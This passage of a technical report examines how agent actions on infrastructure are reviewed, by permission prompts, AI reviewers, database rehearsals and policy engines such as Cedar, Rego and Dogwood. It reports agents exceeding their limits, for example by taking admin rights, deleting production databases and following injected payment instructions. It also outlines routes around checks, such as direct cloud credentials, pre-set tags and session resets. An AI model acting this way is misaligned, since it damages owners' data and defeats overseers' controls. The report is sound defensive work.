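This design works well for comparing an action with the request. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. But the design creates a difficulty for infrastructure as code, because a Terraform plan is the output of a command. A reviewer that can't see output would miss the list of resources about to be destroyed, and would have to work out the effect from the agent's edits and the command to apply them.

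Anthropic has since given auto mode more context, including the state of a repository before commands that might discard work. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists production deployments and database migrations among the actions that auto mode blocks by default on some plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November.

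### False alarms, misses and misread consent

Anthropic's March tests used real actions as well as synthetic ones. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning step reduced that to 0.4%. But the reasoning step also raised the miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

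In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The reviewer would notice this but treat the request as permission, although the user had never mentioned overwriting the history. In other cases, the reviewer took one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

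The same mistake is easy to make when someone asks an agent to cut storage costs. The request gives the agent a reason to delete a database, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to lose the data. The mistake is failing to confirm that someone wanted the change, which is a separate task from spotting a destructive command.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of them. If those included any of the nine that the AI reviewer missed, an owner who knows what they asked for may catch more of an AI reviewer's misses than the testers in the larger experiment did.

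Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer knew too little about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues tested those conditions in April 2026 in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for DevOps tasks with a clear goal but unclear scope, risk or blast radius (how much a mistake could harm), and checked 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

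More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the model never reviewed. Of the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Because it blocked bad actions slightly less often than harmless ones, its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their workload difficult on purpose, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since. But ambiguous clean-up work is common in operations, and teams that use infrastructure as code change their systems by editing project files.

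OpenAI's reviewer was similarly strong on clearer cases, denying 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Attackers can also mislead both human and AI reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues caution about this risk for AI reviewers, and *Are You Sure?* (2026) explores it for people through behavioural experiments.

### Passing suspicious actions to a person

An AI reviewer could make human review more manageable by selecting which actions people see. Suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous, and that the reviewer catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person would then review about 489 actions instead of 100,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous.

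For one group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They blocked slightly fewer of these than the group that reviewed all 18 actions by hand, even though they had only ten prompts to answer.

A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Most of the harm that written rules might have prevented therefore still depended on how people answered approval prompts.

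### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Severity was scored from 0 to 10, and a 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database.

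Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes production changes, and that would raise the manual figure regardless of how well they reviewed. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall without anyone being safer. On the other hand, auto mode allows longer sessions, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage. The result agrees with the experiment, but it doesn't establish that switching to auto mode would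 cut harm by more than half.

### Rehearsals and an AI auditor for databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) comes closer to the work of operating infrastructure. It tested leading models on tasks in live installations of Postgres, a widely used database system, while other programs were using the databases. The models broke these installations 13 times when acting alone.

The agents' commands were usually valid but did damage because of the state of the system. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, yet in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement not to restart the database. Three of those attempts broke a live primary, the server that accepts changes. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the primary, but a second server that answered queries from a copy of the data still depended on them. The storage agent made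 the same kind of mistake when it relied on thirty days without connections.

PostgresAI proposes dividing the work. One model investigates and drafts a change but has no direct write access to the database. An ordinary program rehearses the change on a clone, a working copy of the system. A separate auditor model examines the evidence from the rehearsal, and the program applies only what the auditor approves.

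When PostgresAI replayed the models' changes through this arrangement, the rehearsal and the auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of 378 others that were safe or unclassified. This result doesn't measure the auditor alone, because the rehearsal blocked changes that broke queries or stalled replication without relying on any model's judgement.

The choice of auditor also mattered. GLM-5.3 approved a change after it ran quickly on a small table, although the same change could have dangerously locked a large one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything.

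The author, Nikolay Samokhvalov, is the chief executive of a company that sells database tools. He describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it used the same cases from which the 13 failures came. The sample is also small, so 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 99%. The experiment still suggests that a second reviewer is more useful for rehearsing a command on a clone than for judging it from its text. A rehearsal can show that a query has slowed down or that a copy has stopped updating, if the clone resembles production closely enough for the failure to appear.

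## How policy-as-code checks an agent's action

With policy-as-code, people set the rules before an agent proposes an action, whereas people answering permission prompts and AI reviewers judge each action as it is proposed. For example, a database team might agree that nobody may delete a production database without a recent backup, and a program then checks every proposed deletion against that rule. How far this can replace human approval depends on what information the program has and whether the agent can bypass it.

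### Requests and decisions

A policy takes a request and returns a decision to allow or deny it. The request specifies who is acting, what they want to do, which resource they want to act on, and any other relevant context, such as the time. Cedar, a policy language developed at AWS, uses these four inputs (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). A program called the policy engine makes the decision, and the action waits for it at the enforcement point.

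An instruction in a prompt can have the same wording as a policy, but the model has to apply it to itself because no other program enforces it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

An ordinary permission is a very simple policy that either lets the agent's account delete databases or doesn't. A fuller policy can allow the deletion only if a backup exists. HashiCorp's policy language Sentinel, released in 2017, let teams reject an action based on any available input instead of relying on coarse read, write and admin rights, according to InfoQ (2017). The distinction isn't sharp, because the big cloud providers' permission systems can also take a resource's attributes into account.

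Unlike a test, a policy engine reads a description of the proposed change without running it. It therefore can't discover that a deletion would break a query, as PostgresAI's rehearsals on a clone could, but a team could pass a rehearsal's result to the engine as part of the context.

Cedar's engine always returns the same decision for the same request, data and policies, while an AI reviewer may not. But an AI reviewer can at least attempt a question like "did the user mean this?", which is hard to state in any policy language. Some products now combine the two. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that rules for agents can use the results of AWS's content filters. A rule might forbid a request when a filter is more than 70% confident that it contains violent content, so the decision still depends partly on a model's judgement.

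### Checking the storage plan

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own language, Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* shows how to use it on a Terraform plan. The pipeline saves the plan, and a Terraform command converts it to JSON, a text format that programs can read. The JSON lists every resource the plan would change, with the type of resource, the actions, and the values before and after. In the storage example, the entry for the database might look like this, with most values left out:

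```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.ledger",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "before": { "tags": { "environment": "production" } },
    "after": null
  }
}
```

Suppose the pipeline also fetches records from the backup system and gives them to OPA together with the plan. A rule that requires an owner and a recent, verified backup could then read:

```rego
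package storage.deletions

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    rc.change.before.tags.environment == "production"
    not safe_to_delete(rc)
    msg := sprintf("%s needs an owner and a backup verified in the last 24 hours", [rc.address])
}

safe_to_delete(rc) if {
    rc.change.before.tags.owner != ""
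    checked := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.backups[rc.address].verified_at)
    time.now_ns() - checked < time.parse_duration_ns("24h")
}
```

The `package` line names the rules. The line starting with `deny` adds a message to a list of refusals whenever everything inside its braces is true. The `some` line goes through the resource changes one by one and calls each one `rc`. The next three lines keep only databases of one Amazon type, then those the plan would delete, then those that had a production tag before the change. The line with `not` is true if the database fails the conditions in the second block. The `msg` line writes the reason for the refusal, including the database's name.

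The first line of the second block defines `safe_to_delete`, and the next line requires a non-empty owner tag. The `checked` line looks up when the backup system last verified a backup of this database and converts the date to a number. The final condition requires that verification to be less than 24 hours old. If the backup system has no record of the database, the conditions can't all be true, so the database is not safe to delete.

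The two server resizes pass because the rule covers only databases. The database has no owner tag, and its last verified backup is, say, forty days old. OPA returns one message, "aws_db_instance.ledger needs an owner and a backup verified in the last 24 hours", and the pipeline does not apply the plan. The agent could drop the deletion and resubmit the two resizes, or it could request a new backup and ask who owns the database. That question might reach the finance team. But if someone in IT added their own name as owner without checking, the next plan would pass and the quarterly report would still lose its data, though the company could restore it from the backup.

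The rule reads the tags from `before`, so the agent can't satisfy it by adding an owner tag in the same plan. Unless another rule protects owner tags, the agent could still add one in an earlier plan, where the change would look routine. The backup record is safer evidence as long as it comes directly from the backup system and the agent can't write to it.

Rules also need to account for small details of the plan's format. Terraform sometimes replaces a resource instead of updating it, and the plan then lists both a deletion and a creation, according to Scalr, which sells a platform for running Terraform. The rule above would catch a replacement because it checks for "delete" anywhere among the actions. A rule that checked only for a deletion on its own would miss it, even though replacing a database also deletes the old one.

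Some values aren't known when Terraform makes the plan. In OPA's example of a new server, the plan marks the private address, subnet and security groups as unknown until the change is applied. This limits rules about networks more than rules about deletions, because an existing resource's values are already available.

OPA's tutorial instead uses a rule that estimates the blast radius of the whole plan. Deleting a server scores 10 points, and creating or modifying one scores 1. Creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) scores 10, and deleting one scores 100. OPA approves the plan automatically if it scores less than 30 in total and doesn't change access permissions. The tutorial's small plan scores 11 and passes, while its large plan, which creates three auto-scaling groups and a server, scores 31 and fails.

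The storage plan would score 2, one point for each resized server, and pass. The tutorial gives databases no weight, so deleting one adds nothing to the score. Its check on access permissions also appears never to apply, because it matches only a resource type named exactly `aws_iam`, whereas Terraform's types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial is a teaching example that openly covers only four types of resource, so it isn't a fair test of OPA. But a team that copied it to approve routine changes would have approved this deletion without seeing an error message.

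### Why engines deny by default

An engine also needs an answer for requests that nobody has written a rule about. Cedar denies them. It has two kinds of policy, permit and forbid, and it allows a request *q* only when

(at least one permit matches *q*) and (no forbid matches *q*).

Default deny, which blocks any action the rules don't explicitly permit, suits agents because they may try actions that nobody thought of when writing the rules. But somebody has to write a permission for every legitimate action, and the policy will sometimes block harmless work until they do.

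Prohibitions override permissions so that one team can't accidentally undo another team's prohibition. For example, a platform team might permit the agent to manage everything in its project, while the security team forbids agents to delete production databases. If the permission could win, or if the result depended on which rule came first, the platform team's rule might allow the deletion. In Cedar, adding a permit can never cancel a forbid, and adding a forbid can never allow anything new. A reviewer can therefore check whether the prohibition holds without reading the hundreds of other policies around it.

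Rego leaves these choices to the policy's author. Cutler and colleagues point out that it has no built-in concept of allow or deny, so each team has to make its own conventions, which later readers may find hard to understand. The worked rule above only lists reasons for refusal. If the pipeline treated an empty list as approval, any change the rule doesn't cover would go ahead. OPA's tutorial avoids this by setting the result to false by default and changing it to true only if the plan meets the conditions.

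Even with a sound default, a prohibition can fail without an error. If the production database had no environment tag, the line that checks for "production" would not be true, so the rule wouldn't apply and OPA would report no violation. It would be safer to treat every database as production unless a tag marks it as a test copy.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's engine ignores any policy that causes an error while it runs, for example by reading an attribute that the resource lacks. Ignoring a broken permit policy makes the system stricter, but ignoring a broken forbid policy can allow an action that the policy was meant to block. Cedar's validator rules out most such errors by checking policies against a declared list of types and attributes before anyone uses them.

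### Warnings, overrides and absolute blocks

Sentinel lets teams set the consequence of breaking a rule separately from the rule itself, because they rarely want every rule to block work on its first day. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels. An advisory rule only produces a warning. A soft-mandatory rule blocks the change unless someone with the right authority overrides it. A hard-mandatory rule has no override, so a change that breaks it can go ahead only if someone removes the rule.

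The same rule can be enforced at any level without changing its text. A team might introduce the backup rule as advisory, watch how often it fires, make it soft-mandatory once the false alarms stop, and make it hard-mandatory only for the customer database. In HashiCorp's example, a soft-mandatory rule blocks a plan that would open a server to the whole internet. An owner of the organisation can override the refusal and explain why in a comment box.

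These levels were designed for human engineers, and they work differently for agents. An engineer who sees a warning may stop and think. Advisory is Sentinel's default level, and if an agent runs at night and applies its plan despite warnings, an advisory rule only adds a line to a log. Requiring an override restrains the agent only if the agent's own account can't grant it.

A soft-mandatory rule is a human approval gate that applies only when a change fails the rule. Spacelift, another vendor of infrastructure tools, gives a Rego example that sends every update or deletion to a person for review and lets new resources through. On the storage plan, that rule would require three approvals, while the backup rule would require one. Such rules don't ensure that the person reviews each change well, but they would reduce the number of requests and give a reason for each.

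AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a trial mode for agent rules. The engine evaluates a trial rule on real requests without acting on the result, and counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero for weeks, switching the rule on won't disrupt current work, but the zero could equally mean that the rule never matches anything. New rules are active by default. However, a separate setting can put the whole engine into trial mode, so that even active rules block nothing, and this setting would be easy to forget after a pilot.

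### Where the check happens

The same rule can sit in several places, and each gives it different facts to work with.

| Enforcement point | What the engine can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Between plan and apply | All the proposed changes, with values before and after | Values not yet known, and changes made without a plan |
| The cloud platform | Every request to that provider, from any program | The rest of the plan and the reason for it |
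| The agent's tool call | The caller, the tool and the inputs | What a script does once it starts, and tools that bypass the check |
| The operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those a script opens | What a request means to a distant service |

The plan gives a policy engine the most information about an action. HashiCorp's *Policy as Code* describes how Sentinel checks at this stage and allows or denies the apply step. Engines can also use facts from outside the plan. Styra's *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA* suggests the current time and whether an engineer is on call, and HashiCorp's *What is Sentinel* gives the example of blocking Terraform while health checks are failing.

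But the agent in the storage example may also have the company's cloud credentials. If the pipeline refuses its plan, the agent can send a delete command straight to the provider, and the backup rule never runs. It could do this without bad intentions, simply to complete its task of cutting storage costs. Even a strictly worded rule is only advisory if the agent can bypass the check.

The remedy is mostly ordinary permissions. If only the pipeline's account can delete databases, and the agent can only read systems and propose plans, then every deletion has to pass the rule. Baracaldo makes the same point more generally, asking for engines at enforcement points that "cannot be circumvented". The agent must also be unable to edit the rules, the backup records or the pipeline's configuration.

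Checks on the cloud platform are the hardest to avoid, because the provider runs them on every request. Cutler and colleagues note that AWS, Google and Microsoft each have their own policy languages, and that those of AWS and Microsoft, like Cedar, are organised around who does what to which resource. Some services add a deletion-protection switch on the database itself. A platform check covers only the request to delete one database, so its decision can't easily be based on forty other changes in the same plan.

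Checks on tool calls cover agents that work without plans, but they examine only what the agent passes to the tool. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and later runs it. The tool call contains only the script's name, but the script saves code changes that a rule was supposed to block. Similarly, if `cleanup.sh` deletes a database, the engine gets no information about that database from the request to run the script.

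Their own system, ActPlane, moves the check into the operating system, where it can detect every program that the script starts. For example, a rule can block an agent from committing code until its tests have passed, and the agent receives the reason. An agent could still evade a rule that blocks a program by name if it wrote its own substitute, although the network connections and file writes would remain visible. And at the operating system level, deleting a cloud database may look like any other encrypted connection to Amazon.

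Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, go further and put the agent in a sealed environment. Their research system, Omega, runs each agent at the lowest privilege level and passes all its interactions with tools and other agents through a separate program, which checks them against the rules and keeps a tamper-resistant log. This leaves the agent no alternative route around the checks. Most companies would find this harder with an agent that already has a shell and a set of credentials on an engineer's laptop.

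### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a tool-call check called Policy as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS previewed Policy in December 2025, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, which uses a policy engine to check each one before passing it on. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, users can write rules in Cedar or in plain English, which a model translates into Cedar. Rules in a second policy language, Dogwood, can also take account of earlier actions in the same session.

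AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted, because it can make mistakes confidently and follow hostile instructions hidden in its input. The model can affect the world only through tools, so the check belongs between the model and the tools, outside the agent's own code. Once a team attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. It also omits tools that the rules would always deny from the agent's tool list, so the agent doesn't waste effort on them.

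AWS says this covers only tool traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent with a separate route to a tool can bypass the check, like the storage agent with its own credentials.

The engine also has fairly limited information. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule can refer to the caller's identity, the tool and the tool's inputs. An example in AWS's article on the design also uses the current time. The identity comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the inputs. This makes the backup rule awkward to write. A deletion tool could have an input called `backup_verified`, but the agent would fill it in, and if the agent was wrong about whether anyone used the database, it could be wrong about the backup too. It would be better for the deletion tool to look up the backup itself, or for the company to keep this rule at the plan stage.

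The design of the tools therefore matters as much as the rules. If the agent has a tool that deletes one named database, a short Cedar rule can forbid using it on databases with production names. But when a single tool runs any shell command, the rule has to recognize dangerous commands from their text. AWS's *Limitations* notes that Cedar supports only simple wildcards, not regular expressions, the usual notation for complex text patterns. Even a richer notation wouldn't help much, because there are so many ways to write a command that deletes something.

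### What analysis of Cedar policies can prove

Cedar lacks general loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so its policies can be checked more thoroughly than most software, which engineers test only on some examples. A compiler turns the policies into a logical formula that covers every possible request, and a program called a solver searches for a request that meets a given description.

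For instance, an engineer could check that no agent can delete a production database by having the solver search for a request in which the caller is an agent, the action is deletion, the resource is a production database, and the policies allow it. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the prohibition holds for all requests, including those nobody thought to test. If one exists, the solver can produce it as a counterexample.

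AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports that the company has proved the translation correct with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so a clean result is reliable and any problem reported is real. In Cutler and colleagues' experiments, building and solving the formulas took about 75 milliseconds on average. Rego is more flexible than Cedar, which makes a comparable tool difficult to build, because no general method can decide whether two programs in Rego's language family are equivalent.

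Comparing old and new versions of a policy is probably the most useful everyday application. In one of AWS's examples, a developer splits a long photo-sharing rule into three short ones that look equivalent. The analysis finds that the new version is stricter, because a prohibition on private files now stops people from seeing their own private photos. In another, an added condition seems to make a policy stricter, but the analysis finds that the policy now allows more, such as a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items. A reviewer could easily miss either mistake, and for agents, a policy that accidentally allows more is the more worrying one.

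The analysis can't show whether a rule matches what its author intended. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy, apparently by mistake, requires an amount below 500 and would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Because the policy doesn't contradict itself, a solver would detect the error only if someone specified the intended limit separately for comparison. Likewise, the storage team could prove that agents never delete a database without a backup from the past 24 hours, but that rule would still let an agent delete a backed-up database that the finance report depends on.

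A proof about a policy also assumes that the data the policy relies on is correct. If a production database is wrongly tagged as a test database, a policy that provably protects production databases will let the agent delete it. The proof doesn't apply to requests that never reach the policy engine. The engine can also have bugs, and Cutler and colleagues found nearly two dozen by comparing it with a formal model of the policy language.

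### Speed, adoption and effects on incidents

Speed is the easiest advantage to establish. Cutler and colleagues timed three engines on sample applications. On a document-sharing example, Cedar's median decision took 4 to 5 millionths of a second. Rego's median rose from 76 to 676 millionths as the number of users and documents grew, and its slowest 1% of decisions on the larger set took about 1,900 millionths or more. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, and their examples involve nested groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego doesn't. The timings also exclude fetching data, which a real check on a backup would include.

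The difference in speed between the engines hardly matters for replacing approvals. At 1.9 milliseconds each, two hundred decisions would take less than half a second, while a person would need well over an hour to read as many prompts carefully. Developers who use Cedar report typical decision times below a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. AWS's overview of AgentCore Policy gives no timings, but a call to a gateway is unlikely to be slow enough to change the comparison. Checks in the operating system also add little delay. ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9%, and a much heavier task by up to 8.4%.

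The evidence on adoption is weaker. When AWS released the analysis tools, it counted about 1.17 million downloads of Cedar and named MongoDB and StrongDM among the companies using it in production. Cedar has since joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source infrastructure projects. But automated builds can download the same package thousands of times, and many applications use Cedar to decide which people can see which documents. This evidence doesn't establish how many organisations use rules to stop agents from changing infrastructure, or how many of those rules can block a change.

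There appear to be no published figures on whether organisations have fewer incidents after they adopt policy-as-code, for agents or for people. The closest results come from benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives they tested, including filters on prompts and tool calls. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, using rules a model had written beforehand. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega's rules stopped a range of attacks in a security benchmark.

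The 74% is not a reliable estimate of *r*, the share of bad changes that rules stop, for infrastructure. Sorting someone's email and files is very different from operating databases, and a benchmark contains only the mistakes its creators chose to include. In production, *r* depends on whether anyone wrote rules for the mistakes the agent makes. If the 74% did hold for infrastructure, rules alone would do far better than the people in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6%, and somewhat worse than the AI reviewer, which stopped 89%.

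Companies could measure *r* without much risk by running their rules in trial mode for a few months alongside the existing approvals. They could record what the rules would have refused and what people did refuse, then check which incidents either would have stopped. AWS's count of changed decisions already provides part of the data. Judging which of the refused changes would have done harm is harder, since nobody will have applied them.

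## What written rules miss

A policy engine can apply a rule perfectly and still let a bad change through. A relevant fact may be missing from the request or recorded wrongly. Actions that the rules allow individually may do harm together. An agent may also do something permitted that nobody wanted. Better data and rules about sequences of actions can narrow most of these gaps, but rules are poor at establishing whether anyone wanted a change. This limits the second premise, that people can write rules for much of what gates should catch.

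### Facts missing from the request

The storage agent proposed deleting a database because no program had connected to it for thirty days. A policy engine could easily check that. But the company needs to know whether anyone will want the data again, and no field in the plan records that, so a team can only write a rule about something correlated with it, such as recent connections.

Recent connections are a fairly poor guide to whether a database is still in use. A report that runs every 91 days falls inside a random 30-day window only a third of the time, so the database would look unused the other two thirds. A rule that required 100 days without a connection before shutting a database down would catch the quarterly report but could still miss an annual audit. The company would also pay to run abandoned databases for another 70 days.

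A team could instead ask owners to list the programs that depend on each database, and block deletion of any database whose list has entries. That works as long as people keep the lists up to date. A finance analyst who connects a spreadsheet to a database may not think to add the spreadsheet to the list.

When a fact is missing, whether a rule blocks an action depends on how the rule is written. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which studies rules that a model extracts from written policies, distinguishes rules that block an action while a condition holds from rules that block it until a condition holds. If nobody has recorded whether a database is in use, a ban on deleting databases in use allows the deletion, while a rule requiring evidence of disuse blocks it. *NOMOS* favours requiring evidence wherever a policy calls for authorisation or confirmation. However, conclusive evidence of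 disuse rarely exists, so strictly requiring it would block nearly every deletion.

### Facts that are wrong

A rule that identifies production databases by their environment tag won't protect one with the wrong tag. An engineer may create this problem by copying a test database's configuration and forgetting to change the tag. A team can reduce the risk by checking the tag against other evidence, such as whether the database receives customer traffic, and blocking changes to the database when the two don't match.

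*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much the accuracy of logic rules depends on the source of their facts. The rules had to accept or reject 16 tools that agents might use. Eight were harmless, and eight were copies altered to do something malicious, with their descriptions unchanged. When the facts came only from the descriptions, the rules classified half the tools correctly, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81% with records of each tool's system calls, and to 88% with its observed effects in a test environment. It fell back to 81% with an analysis of the source code, partly because the rules then rejected two harmless but powerful tools. With only 16 tools, each one changes accuracy by about six percentage points, so only the improvement from descriptions to observed behaviour is large enough to take seriously.

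A rule can also check a fact that is accurate but doesn't mean what the rule's writer assumed. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests on office tasks, a rule let the agent delete only files that the user had named. The user asked it to delete file 11. The rule blocked this, but then allowed the agent to delete file 1 because the number 1 appeared in a list in the request. An infrastructure rule that searched the user's message for a database's name could fail in the same way if the database was called `reports`, since the user might use that word to mean something else.

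### Harmful sequences

A check that treats each request separately can miss harm that accumulates. The example policy in Open Policy Agent's tutorial approves plans that score less than 30, with 10 points for each deleted server. An agent that deletes two servers per plan scores 20 and passes every time, and after ten plans it has deleted twenty servers.

The backup rule has a similar weakness. The storage agent could verify a backup, delete the database, and later delete the backup to save more storage. Removing old backups is routine, so the rules might allow every step, but the company would permanently lose the data.

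Preventing this requires a record of earlier actions. Cedar rules can't refer to one, but rules in Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, can. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes these rules and gives an example that permits a share sale only after a matching approval. Adapted to databases, it looks like this:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteDatabase",
    resource
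)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"VerifyBackup"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.database: context.input.database,
        output.verified: true
    }
};
```

The first block permits deleting a database if the condition in the second block is true. `formerly within 1h` searches the past hour of the session for an event, here a call to the backup-checking tool. `::response` limits the search to calls that completed successfully, so a check still running doesn't count. The `eventResource` line limits the search to the resource in the current request. The last two lines require that the check covered the database the agent now proposes to delete, and that it found a good backup.

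If no other rule permits deletion, the engine decides as follows:

| Agent's actions | Decision on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Deletes `ledger` without checking a backup | Deny |
| Verifies a backup of `ledger`, then deletes `ledger` within an hour | Allow |
| Verifies a backup of `orders`, then deletes `ledger` | Deny |
| Verifies a backup of `ledger`, then deletes `ledger` two hours later | Deny |

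This solves a problem with writing the backup rule in Cedar, because the evidence now comes from the backup tool's response. In Cedar, the agent itself would have supplied it as an input.

The rule doesn't protect the backup afterwards. A second rule could forbid deleting the backup of any database the agent has just deleted, but AWS limits each condition to the past 24 hours and to one session. If the agent cleaned up backups a week later, the engine would have no record of the deletion. The program calling the gateway also supplies the session ID, so it can reset any count by starting a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* therefore warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller.

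Dogwood can also add up quantities, for instance to cap the number of servers an agent deletes in an hour. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake to make in such rules. Suppose a policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests denies the third. The two versions differ by one word, and the same mistake would defeat a cap on deleted servers.

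It is less clear whether denied requests count towards a cap. According to AWS's documentation, a request event is recorded for each authorised request, but AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts denied attempts too. A team would be wise to test this before relying on it.

Cedar's analysis tools don't support rules that depend on earlier events, InfoQ reports, so a team can't prove that such a prohibition holds for every possible request. AWS gives this as the reason for creating a separate language.

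Ravindran and Deochake's rules also cover sequences of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. The rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps, and did substantially worse without the parts about combinations. But a language model and a conventional program also got all 20 right when given the full policy. The researchers also designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the test shows that people can write rules for harmful sequences they have thought of, but it doesn't measure how many they would think of.

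### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

Suppose the storage agent finds a test environment with fifty large disks that a colleague has spent two weeks filling with data for a launch rehearsal. The tags are correct, the rules allow agents to delete test resources, and someone has asked for lower storage costs. The agent could delete the disks without breaking any rule, even though nobody wanted them deleted.

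Yu and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in a simulated bank. They hid instructions in documents the agent would read, to trick it into paying an attacker. The rules allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or who appeared in the account's history, and they blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent followed the hidden instructions by paying somebody in the account's history instead. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250, including $40,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

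One rule was supposed to block changes the user hadn't requested, but the program approximated this with simpler tests. It treated a payment as requested if the recipient was familiar, and most other changes as requested if the user's message contained a word such as "update" or "pay". In a travel task, a similar rule let the agent create a calendar event for an attacker because the user had asked it to send an email. If a user asked an infrastructure agent to "cut our storage costs", almost any deletion would probably pass a test like this.

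### Translating written policy into rules

Most companies already have policies written in prose, and models can now translate them into code. In AWS's translation tool, a model splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that the policy language can't express. The model then translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools and their inputs. A compiler checks the grammar and names, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

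AWS lists four kinds of sentence that its tool can't translate. Its examples come from banking, but infrastructure policies contain similar ones:

| Policy sentence | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Agents should always put reliability first. | It contains no condition that a program could test. |
| If a new storage folder is public, make it private. | The engine can permit or deny a request, but can't change it. |
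| Make no production changes at weekends or on public holidays. | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar. |
| Delete at most ten servers a day across all agents. | The history covers only one session. |

The weekend rule is common in operations, and a team could write it in Rego, which has a function for the day of the week. No policy language could express the sentence about reliability.

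The compiler also can't detect when a well-formed rule has the wrong meaning. AWS tells users to compare each rule with the sentence it came from, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

### What the benchmarks measured

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model draft Cedar rules and two kinds of critic check them. Cedar's tools rejected drafts with invalid syntax, contradictions or rules that could never take effect, and another model judged whether the draft matched the original text. They tested the method on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic medical records. The policy had 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand.

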